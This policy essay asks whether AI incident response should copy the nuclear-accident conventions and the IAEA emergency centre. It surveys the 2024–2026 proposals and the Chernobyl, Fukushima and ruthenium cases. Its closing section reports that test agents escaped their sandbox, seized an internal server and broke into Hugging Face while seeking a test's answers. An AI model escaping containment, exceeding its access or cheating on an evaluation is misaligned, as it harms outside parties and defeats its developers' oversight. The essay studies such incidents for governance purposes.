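# Should AI Incident Response Be Modelled on the Nuclear-Accident Regime?

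## The proposal for an AI accident-response body

When an AI system goes wrong in one country and does damage in another, no treaty written for AI settles who has to give warning or who should help. Governments settled both matters for nuclear accidents in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, by signing one convention on early warning and another on assistance. They gave the central role to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in the UN system. An AI accident-response body would similarly receive reports of serious AI incidents, alert other countries and arrange help for those that ask. No such body exists. Since 2024 scientists, company heads and the UN Secretary-General have all made related proposals, but these differ, and most do not call for a response body.

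An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time, and its developer is the company or laboratory that trains it. Many people know these models as chatbots, which answer questions. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as running code or using websites, often with nobody watching each step. Agents are the main reason accident response has become a practical matter, because they can directly do damage on other people's computers and can cross borders without anyone deciding that they should. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sealed test environment and got into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*.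 OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible, according to the Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*.

### Which part of the IAEA is the model

The IAEA does three jobs that discussions of "an IAEA for AI" often conflate. Its inspectors check that states are not turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its specialists write safety standards. It also runs an Incident and Emergency Centre, which shares information quickly in a nuclear emergency and takes countries' requests for assistance. An accident-response body for AI would copy only the emergency centre and the treaties behind it.

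Most people who use the phrase “IAEA for AI” have inspections in mind, usually with some standard-setting. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, finds that the proposals vary but generally describe an institution that would oversee safe development, set and monitor safety standards, and spread the benefits of the technology. Some would have it track advanced chips the way the IAEA tracks uranium. Wasil mentions the IAEA's emergency centre and suggests that a similar entity could keep crisis channels working and make sure developers have emergency plans. But Wasil then examines Iran's secret nuclear programme and, from the equivalent organisation for chemical weapons, the conduct of Syria and Russia. In each case, other governments suspected a state of cheating, and what happened next depended largely on the great powers.

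Those cases are good evidence about enforcement but rather poor evidence about accidents. A government may well ask for help after an accident, though it may also be tempted to keep quiet, whereas it will not ask for help with a weapons programme it wants to hide. Some of the early criticism of the nuclear comparison has the same limit. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) argues from the fear of nuclear war behind the IAEA's founding and from the agency's record in catching weapons programmes. Whether the analogy holds for accidents is a separate and less familiar question.

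Because the phrase is loose, it is also hard to tell what a given speaker wants. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested an organisation similar to the IAEA to coordinate the regulation of AI, according to a wire report on the aggregator QOSHE, *OpenAI’s Altman* (2026). By July he was proposing a US-led forum that would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and open the technology to countries and companies that follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Neither proposal is a plan for responding to an accident, a subject Altman did not take up until September.

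### Who has asked for what

The prominent proposal closest to an accident-response body is an open letter that around 400 scientists from 34 countries published on 13 October 2026. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), they want an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems capable of carrying out cyberattacks. Under containment, developers would at first keep such models cut off from outside networks, with independent oversight. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists want it to make public eventually. They argue that voluntary commitments are not enough. A month earlier, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed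 a White House accord made up of voluntary commitments.

The proposal is for a real institution with incidents in its remit, which no other proposal on the list quite offers. It still covers only part of what the nuclear arrangement provides. A registry records what has happened, but Reuters reports no request for a duty to warn the country whose networks an escaped agent has entered, or for a way to send that country help. The scope is also narrow, since a model that caused havoc in a hospital or a stock market without hacking anything would seem to fall outside it. Containment standards are closer to the IAEA's standard-setting work than to the work of its emergency centre.

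Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. He may be right, but that is a weak reason to forgo incident reporting, since engineering failures are a large part of what any accident regime is for.

Two other initiatives call for shared reporting but name no institution to run it. On 23 September 2026, Altman spoke at a UN Security Council meeting convened by France, the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that Altman called for rapid incident reporting and for secure channels among governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI事故誰通報？* ("Who reports an AI accident?"),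 notes that Altman wanted countries to grade incidents accurately and report them fast, but did not say which international organisation should receive the reports or how soon countries would have to file them.

A policy paper that OpenAI had published two days earlier gave more detail, mostly about using AI to develop the next generation of AI. According to 林, the paper recommends measuring how far that work is automated, defining when a human must step in immediately, and writing rules for classifying, tracking, reporting and responding to incidents, such as common severity levels and reporting thresholds. OpenAI added that none of this amounts to licensing or compulsory review before release, and that each government would decide whether to write the standards into its own law.

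One worry about such a scheme is that a developer that helps set the thresholds for its own reporting has an interest in where they fall. 林 treats whether companies alone would set them as a test of the proposal. The other worry is membership. OpenAI wants the United States to take the lead and lists institutions in ten other countries as partners, including Britain, Japan and Kenya but not China. A warning system for frontier AI that started without one of the main countries building it would have a large gap in its coverage, though OpenAI meant the list as a starting point and it might grow.

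The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, goes a step further because it has been signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise shared alerts about serious incidents, and outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines.

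The remaining proposals are broader, and accident response is at most a small part of them. The oldest comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, Bengio, Hinton and Andrew Yao worked with governance specialists such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). The meeting produced the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (IDAIS, 2024), whose recommendations Gardels reprints in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

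The first recommendation in the Venice statement, on emergency preparedness, is for an international body that would bring national AI safety authorities together and make sure that states adopt a minimum set of precautions: model registration, disclosure, and tripwires, meaning warning signs agreed in advance that oblige somebody to act. Over time, the body could also set standards and use market access to enforce them. The statement mentions incident reporting twice, both times briefly. It says that experts and safety authorities should set up reporting and contingency plans, and that monitoring after a model's release could include central databases of incidents. Despite the recommendation's heading, the proposed body is meant much more for preventing emergencies than for handling them, and the statement does not say whom a government should contact during one.

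Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, make an even broader appeal in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), an essay published in TIME on 17 September. They cite nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as proof that the world has governed global risks before and can do so for AI. Both precedents include accident or outbreak response, but the essay is about existential risk as a whole.

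UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the most recent of these calls on 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. His proposal included more openness about serious incidents and near misses (events that could easily have become incidents), so that countries can learn from one another. The next day, at the Security Council, Guterres compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his argument that people came to trust those technologies because governments held their makers to account. This argument supports oversight of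 developers but leaves open who would help whom after an accident.

Participants at Bridgetown came closer to that subject. Xinhua reports that they wanted countries, especially those in the Global South, to have stronger bodies for handling AI risks, which included response. Countries that train no frontier models can still be harmed by one, and they have the fewest specialists to call on when that happens.

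### The case for using what already exists

Several writers accept the need for preparation but doubt the need for a new organisation. Truby, in *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, argues that governments already have the legal tools and need only agree on how and when to use them. Nuclear accident treaties require rapid notification, the World Health Organization can declare a health emergency, and cybercrime conventions provide round-the-clock contact points. Truby would combine tools like these into a playbook under the United Nations, with a shared definition of an AI emergency, agreed triggers, a basic severity scale, a named global coordinator, and reporting systems that let countries and companies exchange essential information within minutes. Every country would name an office that can be reached at any hour.

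Truby explicitly does not call for a global super-agency. But a coordinator with a severity scale, a reporting system and a contact in every capital would already do much of an accident-response body's work. The disagreement is partly about whether to found an organisation, and much less about whether the work should be done.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) reaches a similar position by looking at past crises, which more often activated existing mechanisms than produced new ones. It therefore recommends drafting agreements in advance. Its model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, which moved fairly quickly once politics allowed because a full draft had been ready for years. For AI, Chatham House suggests that the UN's office for digital technologies could write protocols for cross-border incidents, and that the international network of AI safety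 institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) could host rapid-response teams. It says a formal international organisation may be feasible later, but thinks teams among allied countries are the most feasible path for now, which again raises the problem of which countries are left out.

An essay at Just Security proposes keeping the network and expanding it to include China, with binding commitments to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from AI crosses a border. It also proposes notification agreements between the major economies rather than a new treaty body, on the ground that ratification would take too long. According to the essay, the IAEA's took a decade. This concern applies more to the agency than to the nuclear accident conventions, which opened for signature five months after Chernobyl.

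Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, expressed the most relaxed version of this view when she told Reuters in October 2026 that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems. That may be true inside the Union, but a regional law is a weak basis for warning anyone outside it.

The nuclear precedent gives some support to building on existing institutions. The IAEA was nearly thirty years old and already had staff, members and a budget when the accident conventions gave it new duties in 1986. AI has no comparable agency. The candidates are a UN office and a network of national institutes, neither of which was set up to run an emergency service. Whichever body took on the job would face the same four tasks.

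The body would have to define what counts as an incident and how serious one must be before other countries need to know. This is hard because, as Truby points out, an AI emergency would probably look at first like an ordinary outage or security failure, and proof that AI had played a part might come late or never.

It would need rules on notification: who reports, to whom, and how fast. Altman's speech left the last two of these open.

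The proposed body would have to respond to AI incidents, which goes beyond the reporting that California, New York and the European Union already require. The Future Society, a policy organisation, objects that "reporting is not response" and that the United States has no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous threshold of capability. In some cases, it is unclear what help an outside body could give. For example, if a developer has released a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, neither the developer nor a rescue team can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

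Somebody would also have to investigate the accident afterwards, with access to the evidence. Chatham House notes that private companies hold most of the information about how their AI systems behave and fail.

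## How the nuclear-accident regime works and how it has performed

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Moscow had still announced nothing two days later, when workers at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden began setting off its radiation alarm. The first alarm came just before 7 a.m., according to the Kyiv Post, and the monitor then sounded for every employee who passed it. Jensen and Lindhe report in *Monitoring the fallout* that staff also found raised contamination on the ground. Forsmark's managers had to assume the leak was their own, so they declared an alert and sent away everyone not needed to run the plant.

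The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes what followed almost hour by hour. The institute heard from Forsmark at about 10 a.m. and assembled its emergency team half an hour later. Other Swedish nuclear sites, and then laboratories in Finland and Denmark, also reported raised radiation, which made a leak at Forsmark hard to believe. At 12:15 the news reached a defence laboratory that sampled the air for traces of nuclear weapons tests. Its scientists analysed the latest filter from Stockholm, and the mix of radioactive substances on it showed that a reactor had failed. Weather data showed that the air had passed over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m. the laboratory had given the institute a list of five possible sites, all in the Soviet Union, including Chernobyl.

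Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened, according to Time magazine. At 9 p.m., more than two and a half days after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement admitting an accident and damage to a reactor.

Sweden was partly lucky. Its air-sampling network existed because of the Cold War and was not designed to detect a foreign reactor accident. Some of the institute's own radiation stations registered a rise on 27 April, but staff began collecting their data systematically only on the 28th. *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, a history by Sweden's geological survey (SGU), shows that Sweden was also lucky when the institute asked for flights to map the fallout. The survey's crew had returned from a job in Botswana only the week before, and their aircraft was almost ready to fly.

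An early warning matters because some protective measures work only if taken quickly. Radioactive iodine falls on grass, cows eat the grass, and children drink the milk. The Swedish authorities had farmers keep dairy cows indoors wherever contamination exceeded a limit, and the iodine in dairy milk stayed well below the authorities' maximum. The grazing season had only just begun in southern Sweden, and if the accident had happened a few weeks later, the same delay in warning would have left many more cows in the fields.

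Government experts drafted two conventions in Vienna that summer in under four weeks, and the IAEA's member states adopted both on 26 September. Three states agreed to be bound that same day, as many as the first treaty required, so the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) came into force on 27 October, six months after the accident. The Assistance Convention followed on 26 February 1987, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020). The drafters could work quickly because the IAEA had already been working on guidelines for mutual help in emergencies, and because the conventions required fairly little of the states that would sign.

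### The duty to warn

The duty to notify applies only when an accident meets all the conditions in Article 1 of the Early Notification Convention, which is reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The accident must involve a facility or activity of a state party, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. It must release radioactive material or be likely to. The material must have crossed a border or be able to, and the release must be one that could have "radiological safety significance" for another state.

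The treaty sets no numerical threshold for that significance. The government of the country where the accident happened therefore makes the first judgement about whether it is significant for neighbouring countries, when it probably knows little about the release. The treaty creates no duty if an accident kills workers but its radioactivity stays on site, or if a near miss, however alarming, was unlikely to cause a release.

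The list of covered activities includes nuclear fuel plants, waste sites, transport, radioactive sources in medicine and industry, and power sources in spacecraft. It also includes "any nuclear reactor wherever located", a phrase broad enough to cover the reactor in a submarine. The list omits nuclear weapons, but Article 3 provides that states "may notify" others of accidents outside it. In 1986 the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, including the Soviet Union, declared that they would voluntarily notify others of weapons accidents. Those declarations carry political weight, but each state still decides for itself whether to notify when an accident happens.

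Once the trigger is met, Article 2 requires the state to "forthwith notify" the IAEA and the countries that are or may be physically affected, and to tell them what happened, when and exactly where. It can notify those countries directly or through the IAEA. It must then "promptly" supply the details that they need to protect their people. Under Article 5, these are the facility involved, the assumed or established cause, the likely course of the accident, the quantity, composition and height of the release, the weather, radiation measurements, and protective measures taken or planned. The state only has to provide the data it has at the time, but it must add to them at intervals as the emergency develops.

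Separating the warning from the explanation is probably the most useful piece of drafting in the treaty. A government does not have to understand an accident before reporting it, and can give a provisional cause without promising it is right. Anyone writing a similar duty for AI would want to keep this separation, because OpenAI took days to realise that its own agents were behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

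The IAEA's role is limited. Under Article 4, it passes a warning on to all parties, its member states, any other country that the accident may affect, and relevant international organisations. It gives them the fuller data on request. The convention does not empower it to inspect the site, demand an answer or announce an accident that the state concerned has not reported. Article 7 requires every party to name a point of contact that can send and receive warnings at any hour, and the IAEA keeps the list and a contact of its own. States must also answer follow-up questions from affected countries as far as they reasonably can. They may mark some of the information as confidential, which restricts how recipients can use it.

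Article 8 requires the IAEA, on request, to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system for a country that has no nuclear activities of its own but borders a nuclear state outside the convention. The drafters evidently expected that some nuclear states would not report accidents, and thought their neighbours should have their own instruments.

The treaty requires states to act "forthwith" and "promptly", but it sets no deadline in hours and no penalty. Parties that disagree about the treaty must negotiate, and after a year either can take the dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both procedures when it joins. A state can also withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice. A government that kept quiet about an accident would risk little more than its reputation.

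In return for these soft terms, almost every country the convention needs has joined. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* lists 136 parties. Of these, 31 have a nuclear power plant in operation, including the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran. North Korea is not a party. Stricter duties might well have kept out some of the countries that did join, and a warning treaty would be worth very little without the countries that own the reactors. The Paris Call is no stricter about speed, yet the United States and China have not joined it.

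### The terms on which help comes

Any party to the Assistance Convention can ask another government, the IAEA or another international organisation for help, whether or not the accident began on its own territory. The requesting state must specify what kind of help it needs and how much (Centre for International Law, *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). If it cannot yet tell, it works this out with the party providing help. A government that receives a request must decide promptly and reply, but it may refuse.

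The requesting state directs the operation on its own soil. The country that sends a team appoints someone, in consultation with the requesting state, to supervise its people and equipment day to day. Both sides must protect any confidential information they learn and use it only for the agreed help. The sending country must also make every effort to coordinate with the requesting state before telling the public about its work. Either side can end the assistance in writing after consultation.

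The treaty allows a state to offer assistance free of charge but does not require it. When considering whether to do so, the state must take into account where the accident began and the particular needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities. If the assistance is not free, the requesting state reimburses the costs, though the assisting state can waive or postpone reimbursement at any time.

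Helpers receive generous legal protection. The requesting state must give them immunity from arrest and from lawsuits for what they do in the course of their duties. It cannot tax or seize their equipment, and must ensure its return, decontaminated where possible if they ask. If a foreign team damages property or injures somebody while helping, the requesting state may not sue the team and must deal with claims that other people bring. It must also pay compensation if a team member is hurt or equipment is lost. These liability rules do not apply in cases of wilful misconduct. When they join, states can opt out of the main immunity and liability clauses, or exclude cases of gross negligence.

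Under this bargain, the country in trouble keeps command and accepts most of the legal risk. Few governments would let foreign specialists into a nuclear site without keeping command, and few would send specialists if they had to bear most of the legal risk themselves. Settling these questions in advance means lawyers don't have to negotiate them during an emergency, and this may be the part of the regime that transfers most easily to other technologies. The Assistance Convention had 129 parties by mid-2025 (IAEA, 2025). Uzbekistan and Kyrgyzstan have joined since, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*).

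### The emergency centre and its tools

The IAEA carried out its duties under the two treaties for almost twenty years without a dedicated centre. According to the IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre*, it opened one in 2005 because the use of nuclear technology was growing, as were fears that someone might misuse radioactive material. Governments wanted a single office that could help at any hour, whether the cause was an accident, negligence or a deliberate act.

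According to the IAEA's *From Preparedness to Resilience*, that office has only 29 permanent experts, with more than 200 other staff on standby for a major emergency. Its main tool is the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), a secure website where governments send warnings and read each other's. More than 1,500 people in 173 member states and 21 international organisations use it, so it reaches well beyond the parties to the Early Notification Convention.

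Most of the traffic on USIE concerns situations less serious than a disaster. In the year to mid-2025, its users received information on 35 events reported by member states, about one every ten days, and more than 220 posts about the situation in Ukraine, where the war has repeatedly threatened nuclear plants. The treaty requires states to report an emergency only if it could have effects across a border, but the IAEA encourages them to report smaller events too, particularly ones that might worry the public.

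A public website lists some of the lesser events with their ratings on INES, the international severity scale. The IAEA (2026) listing includes a theft of medical isotopes during transport in Mexico on 7 November 2026, reported on 10 November. It also includes an American trainee who received too high a dose in July after failing to check that a radiation source had retracted. Such events would be of little interest to a neighbouring government, but reporting them means that officials know the system and use it, which they might not if it were needed only once a decade.

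A second system, called IRMIS, collects radiation measurements and maps them, using colours to show where people should shelter or leave. Only 54 states share their data through it, so much of the world is missing. The centre relies on the World Meteorological Organization to forecast where a plume will travel, and the World Health Organization can find hospitals able to treat radiation injuries.

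The Response and Assistance Network, or RANET, is a register of the specialists and equipment that governments are prepared to send abroad. It implements a clause of the Assistance Convention under which states are meant to tell the IAEA in advance what they could offer. PreventionWeb put its membership at 34 states around the time of the network's 2018 manual, when the convention had well over a hundred parties. Many of those parties have no radiation specialists to spare, so the gap is less worrying than it looks, but the promise of mutual assistance still depends on a few dozen governments.

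These governments practise in exercises run by the IAEA, which held thirteen under the conventions in the year to mid-2025. Some tested little more than whether messages got through, while others tested a full response. The largest, in June 2025, simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă power plant and lasted 36 hours. Romania issued a mock request for help, and field teams from eight countries, including Canada, France, Israel and the United States, measured radiation in response. In an earlier exercise that PreventionWeb describes, 22 states answered requests with detailed plans for sending helicopters, detection equipment and medical support, and fifteen IAEA responders worked on them for three days and nights.

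### From control room to neighbouring capital

US rules set time limits for the early stages of a nuclear warning. Suppose operators at a US plant near the Canadian border see their instruments pass a danger level set in the plant's emergency plan. Under the long-standing rules for large power reactors, they must be able to assess the situation and declare an emergency within 15 minutes. They must also be able to notify state and local authorities, who would order any evacuation, within 15 minutes of the declaration. They must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the national regulator, immediately afterwards and no more than one hour after declaring the emergency.

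A plant can declare an emergency before any damage occurs. US plans sort emergencies into four classes, from an "unusual event" to a "general emergency", and a declaration in any class must be reported within one hour. Some lesser events must be reported within four or eight hours, and written reports on significant events are due within 60 days. An operator who is unsure whether an event is serious enough to declare can look up the answer in the plan.

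The treaty, which covers notification beyond the national regulator, sets no numerical threshold. The United States would therefore have to judge whether the release could matter for Canada's safety and, if so, warn Ottawa "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA. The IAEA's emergency centre would check the message against set criteria, such as whether a plant has declared an emergency, before moving into full operation. It would post the warning on USIE for the rest of the world and offer to arrange help. Canada's contact office would then alert its own regulator and provinces, under Canadian rules.

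USIE passes a message on within seconds, and the time goes into deciding to send one. At 07:10 UTC on 1 January 2024, for example, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck the Ishikawa region of Japan. Just over an hour later, the IAEA's emergency manager received a message through USIE that the earthquake might have affected six nuclear power plants. At midday Japan reported that all its plants were operating normally, and other countries received that update within seconds. Nothing had leaked, so the convention did not oblige Japan to send anything.

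### Fukushima

The regime's hardest test since Chernobyl was the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. On 11 March a tsunami knocked out the plant's power supply and cooling, and three reactors melted down over the following days. Japan informed the IAEA on the first day, its contact office stayed in touch, and the agency passed on what it received. The notification system worked as the text of the 1986 convention required.

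This was not enough for governments with citizens in Japan, which wanted to know how bad the accident was likely to become. The IAEA could tell them little beyond what Japan had told it, which was often late and incomplete. Without a common assessment, they made their own. Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, while the United States advised its citizens to stay 50 miles (about 80 kilometres) away. Japan also raised its rating of the accident on the severity scale in steps, reaching the maximum only after a month.

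Critics faulted the IAEA for being slow and for depending on one government's account. Its head at the time, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo within a week to press for better information. He then told the agency's board that the IAEA was not a "nuclear safety watchdog", that member states were responsible for safety, and that the emergency framework dated largely from the 1980s and needed another look. He described the law fairly, since Article 4 gives the agency only the job of relaying information, but he was also admitting that the public had expected a different kind of institution.

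In September 2011, after the accident, member states adopted an action plan that changed the IAEA's role in an emergency. The agency was to analyse the information it received and give governments and the public a view of how events might develop. Its emergency centre has since built tools for this, including one that turns technical data from a reactor into plain language and coloured diagrams. Four of the exercises in the year to mid-2025 were devoted to assessment and forecasting.

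The reform probably fixed the less serious part of the problem. The IAEA now has the staff and methods to interpret data from a reactor accident, but it still depends on the responsible government to provide the data. If that government were unwilling to share, or had lost contact with its own control room, the IAEA would have little to analyse.

Foreign help at Fukushima came largely through direct arrangements between governments, and much less through the IAEA's assistance network. The United States, which had forces stationed in Japan, flew aircraft over the area to map the fallout. The IAEA also sent its own radiation monitoring teams. A rich country with close allies may not need an international body to arrange help, but it may still need one to explain the situation to the rest of the world.

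### Ruthenium-106 and Nyonoksa

Japan reported the Fukushima accident, though other governments complained about the quality of its reports. The regime did worse in autumn 2017, when nobody reported anything. Monitoring stations across most of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel and is not normally found in the air. The amounts were harmless at the stations, but detection over such a wide area implied a large release somewhere. The IAEA asked European governments for their measurements and for any event that could explain them, but none knew of one.

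Scientists learned more about the release than diplomats did. Masson and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium from an undeclared major nuclear release in 2017*, pooled the measurements and traced the release to the southern Urals in Russia. The ruthenium was about two years old and almost free of other radioactive substances, which suggested that it came from a late stage in reprocessing spent fuel. They suggested that the release might be linked to making a radioactive source for a physics experiment. A modelling study by Saunier and colleagues in the same journal that year found that the Mayak reprocessing complex was the most plausible origin and estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels, more than any plant releases in normal operation.

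Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, denied that an accident had happened at Mayak, even though Russia's weather service had measured greatly raised levels of ruthenium nearby. In 2018 a Russian institute convened a commission that included foreign scientists, but the commission did not establish the source, and no state has acknowledged the release.

Even if the release came from Mayak, Russia could argue that it had no "radiological safety significance" for other countries, in which case the convention required nothing. The French radiation institute, IRSN, judged that an accident of this size in France would have called for protective measures within a few kilometres of the site. The people with the most reason to want a warning would then have been those living near the source, whom a treaty about cross-border effects does not protect. The regime's weakness was that the IAEA could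 ask governments about the release but had no right to visit a suspected site or insist on a reply.

The explosion at Nyonoksa, a naval test range on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees on 8 August 2019 and exposed a different gap. Officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice about a brief rise in radiation and then took it down. Rosatom attributed the explosion to tests of an engine with an "isotope power source". American officials later said a nuclear reaction had occurred while a Russian crew was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the seabed.

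The two accounts lead to different results under Article 1. A reactor on a missile is still a reactor "wherever located", so the American version would bring the accident within the treaty's list. A radioisotope source in a military engine is much harder to fit in, because the list mentions such power sources only in space objects and otherwise covers civilian uses. Russia's description of the device therefore also influenced whether the treaty covered it. This may have made no practical difference, because the condition about another state's safety was probably not met in either case. Norway found only minute traces of radioactive iodine in the days afterwards, far too little to endanger anyone. Moscow could choose whether to warn its neighbours, and it gave them very little warning.

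Several Russian stations that monitor for nuclear tests also stopped sending data to the international network in the days after the explosion. Russian officials said that transmission was voluntary. Independent measurement had exposed Chernobyl and had at least narrowed the ruthenium release to a region, but some of the instruments nearest Nyonoksa belonged to Russia, the country that needed to account for the explosion.

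These two cases suggest that the treaties only partly solved the problem of government silence seen in the Soviet Union in 1986. Governments report reliably when the event is minor, as with the stolen isotopes in Mexico, or when concealment would be hopeless, as at Fukushima. But when an accident is embarrassing and has only small effects abroad, the regime depends on goodwill. Neither Russian case proves a breach of the convention, which is a reason to criticise how much the convention leaves to the state concerned.

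### Who has asked for help

Most requests for assistance come from countries where someone has lost, found or misused a radioactive source, and they have rarely involved a power plant. One of the first came from Brazil, just over a year after the conventions' adoption. In September 1987 scrap collectors in the city of Goiânia took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine and spread the glowing caesium powder inside it among family and neighbours. Four people died and the authorities found contamination on about 250. Foreign doctors and radiation specialists came to help under the new assistance arrangements.

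Other requests followed the same pattern. Panama asked for help in 2001 after a radiotherapy clinic gave 28 patients excessive doses, and the IAEA sent a team to find out why. In Georgia, three men gathering wood near the village of Lia in December 2001 found two hot metal canisters and used them for warmth overnight. The canisters were strontium sources from Soviet-era generators. Georgia asked the IAEA for assistance within weeks. Specialists helped plan the recovery of the canisters, and hospitals in France and Russia took the two most badly injured men. The Assistance Convention allows states to request such medical treatment abroad.

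A recent example comes from Liberia, where staff found a radioactive source in a stormwater drain at the country's largest hospital in 2024. The IAEA says its prompt intervention prevented an accident and let the hospital stay open. Liberia joined both conventions that September. The agency can also help member states that have not joined, because the Assistance Convention allows requests from them too. Since Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine has used IAEA assistance more heavily than Liberia has, mainly to get equipment, and the IAEA is rewriting parts of the RANET manual in response to recent such requests.

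This part of the record is good and gets less attention than Fukushima. The countries that ask for help tend to have few specialists and no nuclear industry to protect. They usually have an identifiable object to find or patients to treat, and outsiders know how to do both. The delegates at Bridgetown who wanted countries in the Global South to be able to respond to AI failures described a similar need, though it is much less clear what an AI team would bring.

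The IAEA's emergency centre responds when prevention has failed, and it mostly provides measurement, medical care and advice. The IAEA does not repair reactors, and its assistance cannot replace competent operators. After Chernobyl, the companies that run nuclear plants founded their own association, through which they send teams to review one another's work.

### When the accident happens in a war

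The 1986 conventions were written on the assumption that the affected government could be reached. Military strikes on Iran in 2026 tested that assumption by raising the possibility of damage to its nuclear sites. On 2 March, the IAEA (2026) reported that its emergency centre was operating with a dedicated team, that the regional monitoring network was on alert, and that instruments had so far shown no radiation above the usual background. The conflict limited communications, and in a second statement that day the IAEA (2026) said the centre had tried to reach Iran's nuclear regulator but had so far received no response.

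Iran is a party to the Early Notification Convention and has a working nuclear power plant. It is unclear whether its regulator was unable to reply or had been ordered not to, and the IAEA would not have been able to tell which. The monitoring network in neighbouring countries gave more useful information, as Sweden's had in 1986. It could at least show that no large release had reached those countries.

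On 17 May a drone strike damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant needed its backup diesel generators. The Fukushima accident also began with a loss of outside power, but there the tsunami disabled most of the backup too. According to the IAEA (2026), its emergency centre was running around the clock and had experts on standby to travel. Under the Assistance Convention, the Emirates would have to request help before the experts could go.

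## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and how they were handled

The AI incidents of 2026 did far less harm than a damaged reactor can do. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was mostly copied files, stolen login details and wasted official time. The incidents are still the best available evidence on how AI accidents unfold. In each case an agent did something to outsiders that its developer had not asked for, and people then had to notice it, work out whose agent it was and decide whom to tell.

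Several of the incidents began in tests of models' hacking ability. Developers run these tests before release to learn which safeguards a model needs, so they switch off many of the public version's safeguards. They usually count on the model being unable to reach the internet.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They were looking for the answers. According to the technical report that OpenAI later published, an experimental model never intended for release did most of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, did some of it. The report gives these dates:

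- 27 June: A monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, and the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- 5 July: After an outage, OpenAI found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of an internal server that supplied software to the agents. It took the server offline, made fixes over two days and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
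- 8 July: Agents reached the public internet.
- 11–13 July: Agents got into Hugging Face's live systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: A new alert led OpenAI to investigate strange activity on its own network. Nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face.
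- 20 July: OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files and got in touch. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, told Hugging Face and began shutting down the test.
- 21 July: OpenAI told the public.
- 25 July: OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model. Four days later it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

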